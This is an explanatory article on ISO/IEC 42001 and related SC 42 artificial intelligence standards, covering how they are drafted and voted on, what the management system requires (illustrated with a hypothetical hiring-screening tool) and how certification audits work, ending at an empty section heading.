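# ISO/IEC 42001 and the international standards for artificial intelligence

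## How ISO and IEC write AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how an organization should manage its development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, published it in December 2023. It is the best-known of several dozen ISO and IEC documents on AI, which range from a dictionary of terms to methods for testing neural networks. An organization that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can hire an outside firm to audit it, and can show the resulting certificate to customers and regulators.

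ISO, founded in 1947, is an independent, non-governmental organization with members from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page in a standards seller's catalogue. IEC, founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national bodies, one for each country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. Neither ISO nor IEC can make law. Companies may follow all or part of a standard, or ignore it, unless a contract or a law obliges them to comply. The standards still affect trade, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

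### Requirements, guidance and reports

The verbs in a standard have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Where an organization "shall" keep a record, an auditor can ask to see it and report a failure if there is none. Where it "should" keep one, it can choose not to and still conform. Because auditors can test only requirements, an organization can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which contains them, but not against ISO/IEC 23894, which contains guidance on managing AI risk.

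The rulebook for technical committees is the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Besides the full International Standard, the current edition from ISO/IEC (2026) provides for several lesser documents:

- A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or rescues a draft that failed to win enough votes as an International Standard. It may contain requirements. Publication takes a two-thirds majority of the committee's participating members voting.
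- A Technical Report (TR) is purely informative and contains no requirements, recommendations or permissions. A simple majority is enough.
- A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) answers an urgent market need. It may contain requirements, also passes by simple majority, and lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into something else.

### The committee

ISO and IEC share their work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 resolved to create a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The same resolution appointed Wael William Diab, of the United States, as chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. ANSI holds SC 42's secretariat, which circulates drafts, organizes meetings and keeps projects on schedule.

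At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 added societal concerns to its programme and agreed to take over JTC 1's work on big data. Five working groups now cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. SC 42 also runs joint groups with other committees on subjects such as testing and health.

In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published documents for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, along with 22 in development, 31 participating members and 16 observers. By September 2024, according to the committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), it had 32 published documents, 44 in development, 40 participating members and 25 observers. (Another page of the plan gives 45 participating members, but 40 fits its total of 65 national bodies.) iTeh's catalogue listed 45 published documents in April 2026, and at least two more were published by the end of June.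 The total of 45 slightly overstates the committee's output of AI standards, because at least 13 are Technical Reports and several belong to the inherited big data programme.

### From proposal to publication

As ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced, a single edition of the Directives replaced the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements on 5 October 2026. The voting rules below come from that edition. ISO/IEC 42001 was developed under an earlier edition, but its dates show how long each step can take.

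A management system standard governs how an organization sets policy, assigns duties and checks itself. Each one needs a justification study before anyone can propose it. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard in October 2019 and approved the justification study in April 2020.

**Proposal.** A national body or another party entitled to do so proposes a new work item. Participating members vote by correspondence over 12 weeks, which the chair can shorten to eight. Approval requires two-thirds of those voting. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to work on it. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 and assigned it to the working group on foundational standards.

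**Drafting and committee comments.** The nominated experts revise a working draft until they reach consensus on it. The secretariat then circulates a committee draft for at least eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. No vote is required at this stage, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

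At the enquiry stage, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote, including those that never joined the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition can be harder to meet. For example, if all 40 of SC 42's participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour meet the first condition, but 11 votes against exceed a quarter and defeat the draft, even if the other 29 are in favour.

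National bodies may consult the public before they vote. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, invited comments on the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023. Anyone with a free BSI account could read the draft and respond.

If the enquiry vote succeeds and the text needs no technical change, the committee can go straight to publication. Otherwise, a final draft goes to all national bodies for a six-week vote, which must pass the same two tests. Nobody can change the draft's technical content at this stage, and comments are held for the next revision. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), is dated 22 September 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, according to the record of the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2023).

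ISO/IEC 42001 took about 38 months from approved project plan to publication, and a little over four years from the first advisory group. Three years is a common allowance, and members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 moved at least four projects to a 36-month timetable at a single meeting (*Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The limit is now stricter. ISO (2026) told committees that projects will be cancelled automatically if they don't reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. Counted from October 2020, ISO/IEC 42001 would have met that limit with about a month to spare.

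This timetable is slow for AI. By February 2024 SC 42 was amending its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, to cover generative AI. That April it reset the schedule, with a committee draft due in October 2025 and publication in October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. The committee can leave a first edition unchanged for up to five years after publication, then confirm it for up to 12 more. It can start a revision at any time, but a revision repeats most of the same stages.

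### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, contains the definitions that the other documents rely on. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined.

This is a broad definition. It does not mention learning, so an expert system built from hand-written rules can qualify, as can a neural network. It also covers the whole system, including the software, data and interfaces around the model. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organizations that provide or use products or services that rely on AI systems, so the definition helps determine which of a company's products its managers must consider and which an auditor can ask about. If a bank's managers thought of AI as only machine learning, they could overlook a rule-based credit scoring tool.

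Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, said the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 is meant to give a common language to an unusually mixed group, from data scientists to regulators and social scientists. The terms also have to work across documents. The standard on AI life cycles borrows processes from ISO/IEC 22989, and the specification on explainability uses its account of the life cycle, so an error or gap in ISO/IEC 22989 spreads to other documents. Shared definitions don't ensure safety, since two companies can define an AI system the same way and one can still build a dangerous system.

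### The technical documents

Most of SC 42's other work concerns the properties of AI systems and how to build and check them. The entries below follow iTeh's catalogue as of April 2026 and BSI's *ART/1*, the June 2026 work list of the British committee that mirrors SC 42.

| Function | Document | Type | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning framework | ISO/IEC 23053 | International Standard | Published 2022; generative AI amendment planned for October 2026 |
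| Bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical Report | Published 2021; a later Technical Specification covers treatment of bias |
| Robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 Technical Report, part 2 International Standard | Published 2021 and 2023; part 3, on statistical methods, not in the April catalogue |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 | Parts 1–5 International Standards, part 6 Technical Report | All six published, the last in 2026 |
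| Life cycle | ISO/IEC 5338 | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Planned International Standard | Not in the April catalogue of published documents |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 | Technical Specifications | Part 2 published 2025; part 3 at the approval stage in June |
| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | Published 2024; successor, TS 22440, in progress in June |

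BSI marks its own British editions of several SC 42 documents as withdrawn, including ISO/IEC 42001. The international editions remain in iTeh's catalogue.

SC 42 began with Technical Reports on some of the subjects closest to safety, including TR 5469, on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective function, such as a robot's emergency stop, working when needed. The report describes risks and methods for using AI inside such a function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to help design safety functions. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot hold a manufacturer to it. TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. In April 2024, SC 42 split it into three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, and aimed to publish them by 1 April 2026. BSI still listed the project as unfinished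 in June.

Other documents describe methods but don't set a pass mark. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 covers the use of formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour, to establish robustness. TS 4213 specifies ways to measure how well a machine learning model sorts items into classes. TR 24028, a survey of trustworthiness, explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. A developer can use these documents to test a system in a way that others can understand and repeat, but someone else has to decide how good a result must be for a given purpose.

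### Who takes part

Experts in working groups write the text, and national bodies vote on it, with one vote per country. Outside organizations with liaison status can comment and contribute but cannot vote.

SC 42 had more than 800 experts in September 2024, and about 250 people attended its plenary meetings. Participating members appoint the experts, who then act in a personal capacity and not as their country's official representatives. ISO and IEC do not pay them a salary. In most cases an employer, often a technology company, consultancy or testing firm, pays for their time and travel.

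Eight organizations had committee-level liaison status in December 2020, and ISO listed 26 in June 2026. The 26 include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, UNESCO, the European Commission and several industry associations. Organizations at this level can nominate experts and propose new work. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a narrower status that only lets it join a working group.

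American and Chinese participants both hold important positions. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's November 2024 list, the chair, the committee manager and the convenor of the data group came from the United States, and the convenor of the computational methods group came from China. Japan held as many posts as the United States, with two convenors and a group secretary. The two rivals also work together on particular texts. In April 2024, SC 42 backed one Chinese and one American expert as joint editors of a proposed standard on measuring AI performance. More than a third of the national bodies in SC 42 come from developing countries, though membership does not come with funding for experts to attend.

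Critics argue that the system favours large firms. Drafting takes years, and a big company can release staff for it far more easily than a consumer group or a start-up. The Directives let a committee cap the number of experts from each country or liaison organization in a working group, but the cap doesn't apply per employer, so a multinational can have staff in several national delegations. It is hard to measure the extent of this in SC 42 because the participation figures in its business plan aren't broken down by employer.

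Defenders reply that no firm has a vote. A company that wants a clause has to persuade other experts, then its own national body, then enough other countries to pass both tests at the enquiry stage. National bodies must also take account of all relevant interests at home. Even a powerful country can lose. In April 2024 SC 42 agreed to hold a second ballot on a proposed specification for lightweight AI systems over the objection of the United States, whose standards body runs the secretariat.

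The reply holds against capture by one company or government. It is weaker against a preference that most of the industry shares, such as for flexible process requirements over fixed performance limits. Company staff in many delegations may hold the same view without coordinating. National bodies also vote late in the process. They can reject a finished draft or ask for changes, but by then the people who prepared the early drafts have chosen its structure and most of its wording.

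### Who pays

National bodies pay for the secretariats they run, and hosts or sponsors pay for meeting rooms, because the Directives forbid participation fees. ISO's central office is funded mainly by members' subscriptions and by income from standards, which ISO and its members sell under copyright. Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists the 51-page document at 375.02 Australian dollars, including tax, for a single-user licence. That is a small expense for a company preparing for an audit, but the standards refer to one another, and the price adds up for a researcher, a journalist or a small firm that needs several.

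The paywall is a particular problem for a standard that leads to certificates, because a customer who sees a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 cannot read the requirements behind it without buying them. Members of the British public could, however, read the draft for free while it was open for comment. Defenders of the paywall usually argue that sales help pay for editing, translation and administration, and make ISO and its members less dependent on governments or corporate donors. SC 42 has obtained an exception for its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which is free to download, and in April 2024 members asked for its generative AI amendment to be free too. The case for free access is stronger when a standard supports legislation, and the EU's highest court ruled on access to such standards in 2024.

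## What ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards require

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain its requirements. ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in its other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of those can add AI to its existing policies and reviews. The clauses form a cycle in which the organization plans, carries out its plans, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

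| Clause | What the organization does | Main documents and records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Identifies its role, its interested parties and the boundaries of the system | Scope of the AI management system |
| 5 Leadership | Sets policy and assigns responsibility | AI policy |
| 6 Planning | Sets objectives and risk criteria, assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls | AI objectives, risk assessment process, impact assessment results, Statement of Applicability, risk treatment plan |
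| 7 Support | Provides resources and competent staff | Evidence of competence |
| 8 Operation | Applies the controls and repeats the assessments | Results of every risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitors, audits itself and reviews the system | Monitoring results, internal audit results, management review decisions |
| 10 Improvement | Corrects failures and their causes | Record of each failure, the action taken and its result |

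A hypothetical example shows how these parts fit together. A company with 200 employees sells employers a tool that reads job applications and recommends which candidates to interview.

### Context, leadership and support

Clause 4 requires the firm to determine its role for each AI system. Here it develops and provides the tool, the employers are its customers, and the applicants are "AI subjects". An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. The applicants are therefore interested parties, even though they have no contract with the firm. The firm must identify the relevant requirements of its interested parties and decide which of those requirements the management system will address. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

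The firm then sets the scope, which limits what an auditor will later examine. It includes the development, sale and support of the screening tool, and leaves out the chatbot that office staff use to draft emails.

Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy that commits the firm to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones, and to continually improving the management system. Top management must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on how well it works. Among other things, Clause 7 requires the firm to have evidence that the people who test the tool for bias are competent to do so through education, training or experience.

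### Assessing risks and impacts

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements specific to AI. The firm must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It decides that the tool's selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. This figure comes from a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, not from ISO/IEC 42001. The firm also adopts the 80% minimum as one of its AI objectives, which must be measurable where practicable.

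The risk assessment process (6.1.2) has to give consistent and comparable results when repeated. It has three steps:

1. **Identify** risks that help or hinder the organization's AI objectives. The firm tests its tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool recommends 300 of the men (30%) and 210 of the women (21%), a ratio of 0.70.
2. **Analyse** the possible consequences for the organization, individuals and societies, and the likelihood where applicable. If employers use the tool on 10,000 similar women a year, the nine-point gap means 900 fewer recommendations than at the men's rate. The firm could also face legal claims and lose customers. It rates the likelihood as high, because the gap has already appeared in testing.
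3. **Evaluate** the result against the risk criteria and set priorities. A ratio of 0.70 fails the firm's 0.80 criterion, so the risk needs treatment.

For the same tool, the AI system impact assessment (6.1.4) must cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies in the place where the tool will operate. The firm foresees that busy employers will reject applicants the tool does not recommend and won't read their applications. A lower recommendation rate would then lead directly to fewer interviews. The firm must consider this finding in its risk assessment, even though the impact assessment comes later in the standard.

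The impact assessment clause in ISO/IEC 42001 requires assessments at planned intervals and when the organization proposes significant changes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with American and EU frameworks, describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact. The clause has no such limit, though the guidance in Annex B lets the organization define the circumstances that call for an assessment.

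### From risk treatment to the Statement of Applicability

In risk treatment (6.1.3), the firm uses the assessment to choose a set of controls. It could withdraw the tool, but it decides to reduce the risk. It works out which controls it needs, then compares them with the list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It can add its own controls and, under Annex A, does not have to use every control listed.

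Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in nine groups, with ten stated objectives. The group on the AI system life cycle has two objectives, one for managing development and one for the stages of the life cycle. The other groups cover policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Many summaries, including Dhiman's, list nine control objectives instead of ten.

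Five of the controls are particularly relevant to the screening tool:

- **Data quality (A.7.4).** The organization sets requirements for its data and ensures that the data meet them. The firm finds that most of its training examples came from employers that had hired few women, and obtains a more balanced set.
- **Verification and validation (A.6.2.4).** The organization defines how it will test the system and the criteria for using those tests. The firm will not release a version with a ratio below 0.80.
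- **Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6).** The organization defines what the system needs once it is running, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates. The firm will calculate the ratio every month for each employer.
- **External reporting (A.8.3).** Interested parties need a way to report adverse impacts. The firm adds an online form for applicants.
- **Reporting of concerns (A.3.3).** The organization sets up a process for raising concerns about its role with an AI system. Annex B recommends anonymous or confidential reporting and protection from reprisals, which would matter to an engineer who thinks a bias test was rushed.

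The firm records its choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It applies 35 of the 38 controls and excludes the three on using AI systems because, within the chosen scope, it develops and sells the tool but does not use it. The firm addresses possible misuse by employers, who do use the tool, through the controls on user information and customers. The justification for the exclusions would fail if the firm began screening its own applicants with the tool.

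After retraining, the tool recommends 260 of the 1,000 women in the test, or 26%. The ratio rises to 0.87, which meets the firm's criterion. The remaining gap of four percentage points means 400 fewer recommendations for every 10,000 women. Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept this residual risk, and the applicants have no part in that approval.

The other three annexes support these choices. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Organizations must consider this guidance, but they do not have to justify in the Statement of Applicability which parts they follow. Annex C lists 11 possible objectives, such as fairness, safety and privacy, and seven sources of risk, such as poor training data and a complex operating environment. Annex D explains how to combine the AI management system with other standards, including sector-specific ones. For example,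 a maker of medical software could use the AI management system alongside ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices.

### Operation, monitoring and correction

Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out the plan. The firm must apply its controls, keep evidence that it followed its processes, and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes. It must also control outside products and services that are relevant to the management system, such as a model it licenses from another company.

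Clause 9 requires the firm to decide what to monitor, how and when. Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide for privacy professionals, that this gives an organization considerable freedom. The firm must also audit itself at planned intervals, using auditors who can be objective. The engineers who built the tool should not audit their own work, so a company of 200 people may have to bring in someone from another team or hire an outsider. Top management must review the audit results.

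Six months after release, the monthly check shows that the tool has recommended 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 450 of 2,000 women (22.5%) at one large employer. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, below the firm's own limit, so the firm treats this as a nonconformity, a failure to fulfil a requirement.

Clause 10 then requires the firm to control the problem, deal with its consequences and consider whether it needs to remove the cause. The firm suspends the tool's recommendations for that employer and investigates. The employer had asked for extra weight on continuous employment, which lowered the scores of applicants who had taken career breaks, more of them women. The firm removes the setting and runs the month's applications again. The tool now recommends 540 women, 90 more than before, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The firm asks the employer to reconsider those 90 applicants,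 checks whether other customers use the same setting, and adds career breaks to its release tests. It records the failure, its actions and their results, and later checks whether the correction worked.

The standard's approach is most useful in cases like this one, where a one-off test before release would have missed the problem because it began with a customer's later request. But the firm could correct the problem only because it had chosen to measure the ratio, to measure it separately for each employer, and to set the limit at 0.80.

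### ISO/IEC 23894 and the meaning of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies that approach to AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024). ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty", but its risk assessment must still identify risks that help or hinder the organization's AI objectives.

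An effect in this sense can be good or bad. The screening tool might fill vacancies faster than expected, or it might disadvantage women, and both possibilities are risks. Safety engineers generally use "risk" only for harm, combining its likelihood and severity. According to a note in the CEN-CENELEC text, the two meanings often cause confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organization adopt a view of risk suited to its context, including the safety engineers' definition.

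An organization's choice of objectives can determine whether it notices a harm at all. Suppose a company that sells hiring software has only one AI objective, to cut employers' hiring time by a third. The software could select women at a lower rate and still meet that objective. The company might consider the disparity in its risk assessment only as a threat of lawsuits or lost sales. That threat would look small if the company expected few complaints, and applicants who never learn why they were rejected are unlikely to complain.

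The impact assessment partly corrects for this because it starts with the effects on people, whatever the organization's objectives are. Once the organization has identified a risk, it must also assess the consequences for individuals and societies. It must consider the results of the impact assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how much weight to give them against commercial aims.

The practical advice in ISO/IEC 23894 is more specific to AI than its definition of risk. It recommends:

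- keeping an inventory of where the organization develops or uses AI;
- talking to diverse groups inside and outside the organization, who can help define fairness criteria and identify where a system needs human oversight;
- comparing the risks of a new AI system with those of the system it replaces;
- tracking how people use a system after its release, while recording any contractual or other limits on doing so;
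- watching for the loss of human expertise as staff rely more on AI.

Following this advice, the screening firm could ask applicants' groups whether an 80% ratio is a reasonable limit and compare its tool with human recruiters, who may also favour men. Many clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 only refer the reader to ISO 31000, so a firm needs both documents.

### ISO/IEC 42005 and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives limited guidance on how to do one. In May 2025, ISO and IEC published more guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It covers how to run the assessment and what to document, including the system's purpose, data, models, place of use, affected people, benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. Its annexes include a classification of harms and benefits and a sample template.

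Under the final draft of January 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), organizations should consider a new assessment when a system's users, data, performance, legal setting or intended use changes, and should complete it before making the change. For instance, if an employer asked to use the screening tool for promotions, the firm should assess the effect on existing employees before agreeing.

The same draft also suggests ways to limit the work. An organization may assess only "high-risk" systems, provided it documents what it means by that term. It can use a short initial assessment to decide which systems need a full one. This saves effort on harmless systems, but an organization that defines high risk narrowly will examine fewer systems in depth.

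The definitions of impact assessment also differ. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a process in which the organization identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts, while the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines it as one in which the organization considers them. Under the newer wording, an assessment could end without any action, although the draft also has a section on measures to address harms.

Like ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so organizations cannot be certified against it. They can use these two documents or another method to meet the related requirements in ISO/IEC 42001. Davies suggests building on the data protection impact assessments that many companies already carry out. These are a sensible starting point, but they could miss effects on groups and society if they cover only the use of personal data.

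### Why there is no pass mark

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum accuracy, a maximum bias or an acceptable level of danger. The guidance in Annex B mentions "acceptable error rates" but leaves the organization to set them. It gives the example of the F1 score, which combines how many of a system's positive results are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. An organization can decide that F1 is a suitable measure, then choose the score its system should reach.

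Suppose a second firm sells a tool identical to the first version of the screening tool, with a ratio of 0.70, but has set its limit at 0.65. It carries out the same assessments, its managers accept the risk, and it releases the tool without retraining. For every 10,000 women, its tool makes 900 fewer recommendations than it would at the men's rate, compared with 400 fewer for the first firm's tool. Both firms can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. A monthly ratio of 0.75, which led the first firm to suspend its recommendations, would not count as a failure at the second.

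An organization can also change its limits. When a system cannot meet its criteria, Annex B lists the performance requirements among the things to reconsider, along with the system's intended use and the effects on people. Changing the requirements can be reasonable, for example when nobody could meet an early target, but a firm could also do it merely because of commercial pressure.

This freedom has limits, because both firms must commit to meeting applicable legal requirements, and anti-discrimination law may rule out what the second firm accepts. They must also document their assessments, which lets an internal auditor or a worried manager challenge them. Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for an organization's processes that leaves the meaning of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The EU AI Act, by contrast, classes many recruitment systems as high-risk.

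ISO/IEC 42001 sets no fixed figures because it has to apply to organizations of every size, and Annex D names sectors as different as health, defence, finance and employment. No single error rate could suit both a film recommendation service and a cancer screening system. Even within recruitment, a measure that works for ranking thousands of applications may not suit a firm that hires five people a year. Fixed figures could also become outdated in the years between revisions.

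Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and thinks this will suit organizations already developing their own frameworks, but not those looking for a complete set of rules. The case against a universal threshold is strong, but it is not a reason to let organizations keep their own thresholds private. A duty to publish them would work in any sector and would let employers and applicants compare the two screening firms. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to make their controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and Annex B lists accuracy and performance among the information they can choose to give users.

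## How certification works and what a certificate shows

An employer choosing between the two screening firms would probably never see their limits or test results, and might see only that both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. How much the employer can learn from the certificates depends on who issued them, what the auditors examined and which activities each firm put in scope.

### Who checks whom

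A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, such as BSI or the German firm DQS. ISO does not issue certificates itself, as its annual survey states (ISO, 2017). An accreditation body assesses the certification body's procedures and staff. Accreditation bodies include the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. They recognize one another's work through an international arrangement, now run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). Its predecessor, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

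Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. A buyer who relies on a certificate should therefore check who accredited the issuer and for which standard.

The audited company chooses and pays its certification body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, sets out rules meant to counter this. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. These rules keep auditors from judging their own advice, but a client can still move to a certification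 body known to be more lenient, and only the accreditation body is well placed to notice if many do.

### The audit

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for auditing any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a draft Japanese edition of ISO/IEC 42006 with the same technical content, describes much of the procedure.

The company first proposes a scope. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all the important processes and risks related to the AI systems, and that the Statement of Applicability, the company's list of controls, reflects them. If the company shares a database with another firm or outsources part of its work, it must include that connection in its risk assessment. The screening firm, for example, could leave out the office chatbot because it is a separate system, but it could not certify the sale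 of its tool and leave out the training of the model inside it.

Before the audit, the company must tell the certification body about any relevant records it considers too confidential to show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit properly without them, the audit cannot begin until the company arranges access. This rule matters a great deal for AI developers because their most important evidence is often secret. But the certification body decides what it needs to see, and it may accept a description of a test when a sceptical outsider would want the results.

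The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the design of the management system on paper, including the AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the company has met its own objectives. They can do some of this remotely, but only after a documented analysis of the risks to the audit.

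At the screening firm, the auditors might ask for the monthly selection ratios at 12 employers and find that staff skipped the check at one of them for two months. That would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the firm could submit a plan to correct it. If the firm had never done an impact assessment, that would be a major nonconformity, and the firm would have to fix it before receiving a certificate. The auditors would not normally run the tool on new applications to calculate the ratio themselves.

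People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year and a recertification audit before it expires (KPMG, 2025). Surveillance audits are shorter and examine only part of the system. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the company doesn't correct serious failures.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 changed

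ISO/IEC 42006 was published on 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025), more than 18 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Certification bodies were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before then, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited one in November 2024, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. At that time, a certification body could rely on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires auditors to be competent but leaves the certification body to define competence in each field.

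| Subject | General rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Addition in ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's background | Certification body sets the criteria | Four years' work in IT or data protection, one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of training |
| Audit time | Certification body sets a procedure for calculating it | Binding method of calculation in an annex |
| Outsourcing of audits | Allowed with safeguards | Not allowed, though individual outside auditors and experts can take part |
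| Insurance | Adequate cover or reserves | Cover in proportion to clients' turnover |
| Certificate | Scope, dates and other basic facts | Version of the Statement of Applicability, and a notice that the certificate does not authorize product labels |

Audit time matters because a certification body can cut its price by sending fewer people for fewer days. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it can divide the calculated time among its auditors but cannot reduce the total. It must add time when it needs to check how a client has corrected a failure.

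The audit team must understand bias, data quality, impact assessment and all the controls in Annex A. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Individual auditors can have gaps in their knowledge if their colleagues fill them. For instance, one member might know language models and another recruitment.

These requirements are modest. A year of work with AI systems is enough to follow a bias test at the screening firm, but it would be little preparation for judging whether a frontier developer had properly tested a model for help with biological weapons. Lead auditors normally need to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years from 2026 they can instead count three audits of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Without an exception like this, few people could have qualified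 to lead the first audits.

Certification bodies have gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 gradually. UKAS accredited its first, BSI, in November 2025, according to a company announcement in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI already held accreditation from RvA. ANAB accredited DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026), and BSI announced its own ANAB accreditation in March (BSI, 2026). Certificates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore look alike even though different rules governed the auditors' qualifications.

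### Reading a certificate

The entries below come from *Certificate No. 450027* (2026), the published certificate of Auditdata, a Danish company that makes software and equipment for hearing clinics.

| Part | Entry | What it means for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Auditdata A/S, Copenhagen | The certificate covers this company, and a supplier or partner would need its own |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The auditors checked a management system |
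| Scope | Use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting, and in internal processes | Other activities are outside the certificate |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 02, 12 March 2026 | The customer must ask for this document to learn which controls apply |
| Labelling | No authorization to label products, processes or services | Auditdata cannot present a product as certified |
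| Last on-site audit | 2 April 2026 | Later changes await the next audit |
| Decision | 9 April 2026 | The certification body decided a week after the audit |
| First surveillance | By 9 April 2027 | Auditors will return within a year |
| Validity | 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029 | The certificate lasts three years if Auditdata keeps conforming |
| Verification | Code for the website of LL-C, a certification body | Anyone can check whether the certificate is still valid |

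The scope is the most informative entry, and it covers how Auditdata uses AI in its own work, including work on its products. Nothing in it indicates that the auditors assessed an AI feature in the hearing software a clinic might buy. If Auditdata used a coding assistant to write ordinary software, that use would fit the scope even if the finished product contained no AI. The text also names no accreditation body, so a careful customer would look for an accreditation mark or ask LL-C.

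A company that wants a mark on an AI product needs a different kind of certification, under ISO/IEC 17065. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 notes that a product scheme can reuse the results of a management system audit to avoid testing the same thing twice (ISO, 2025). The scheme would still need its own product requirements.

### How many organizations are certified

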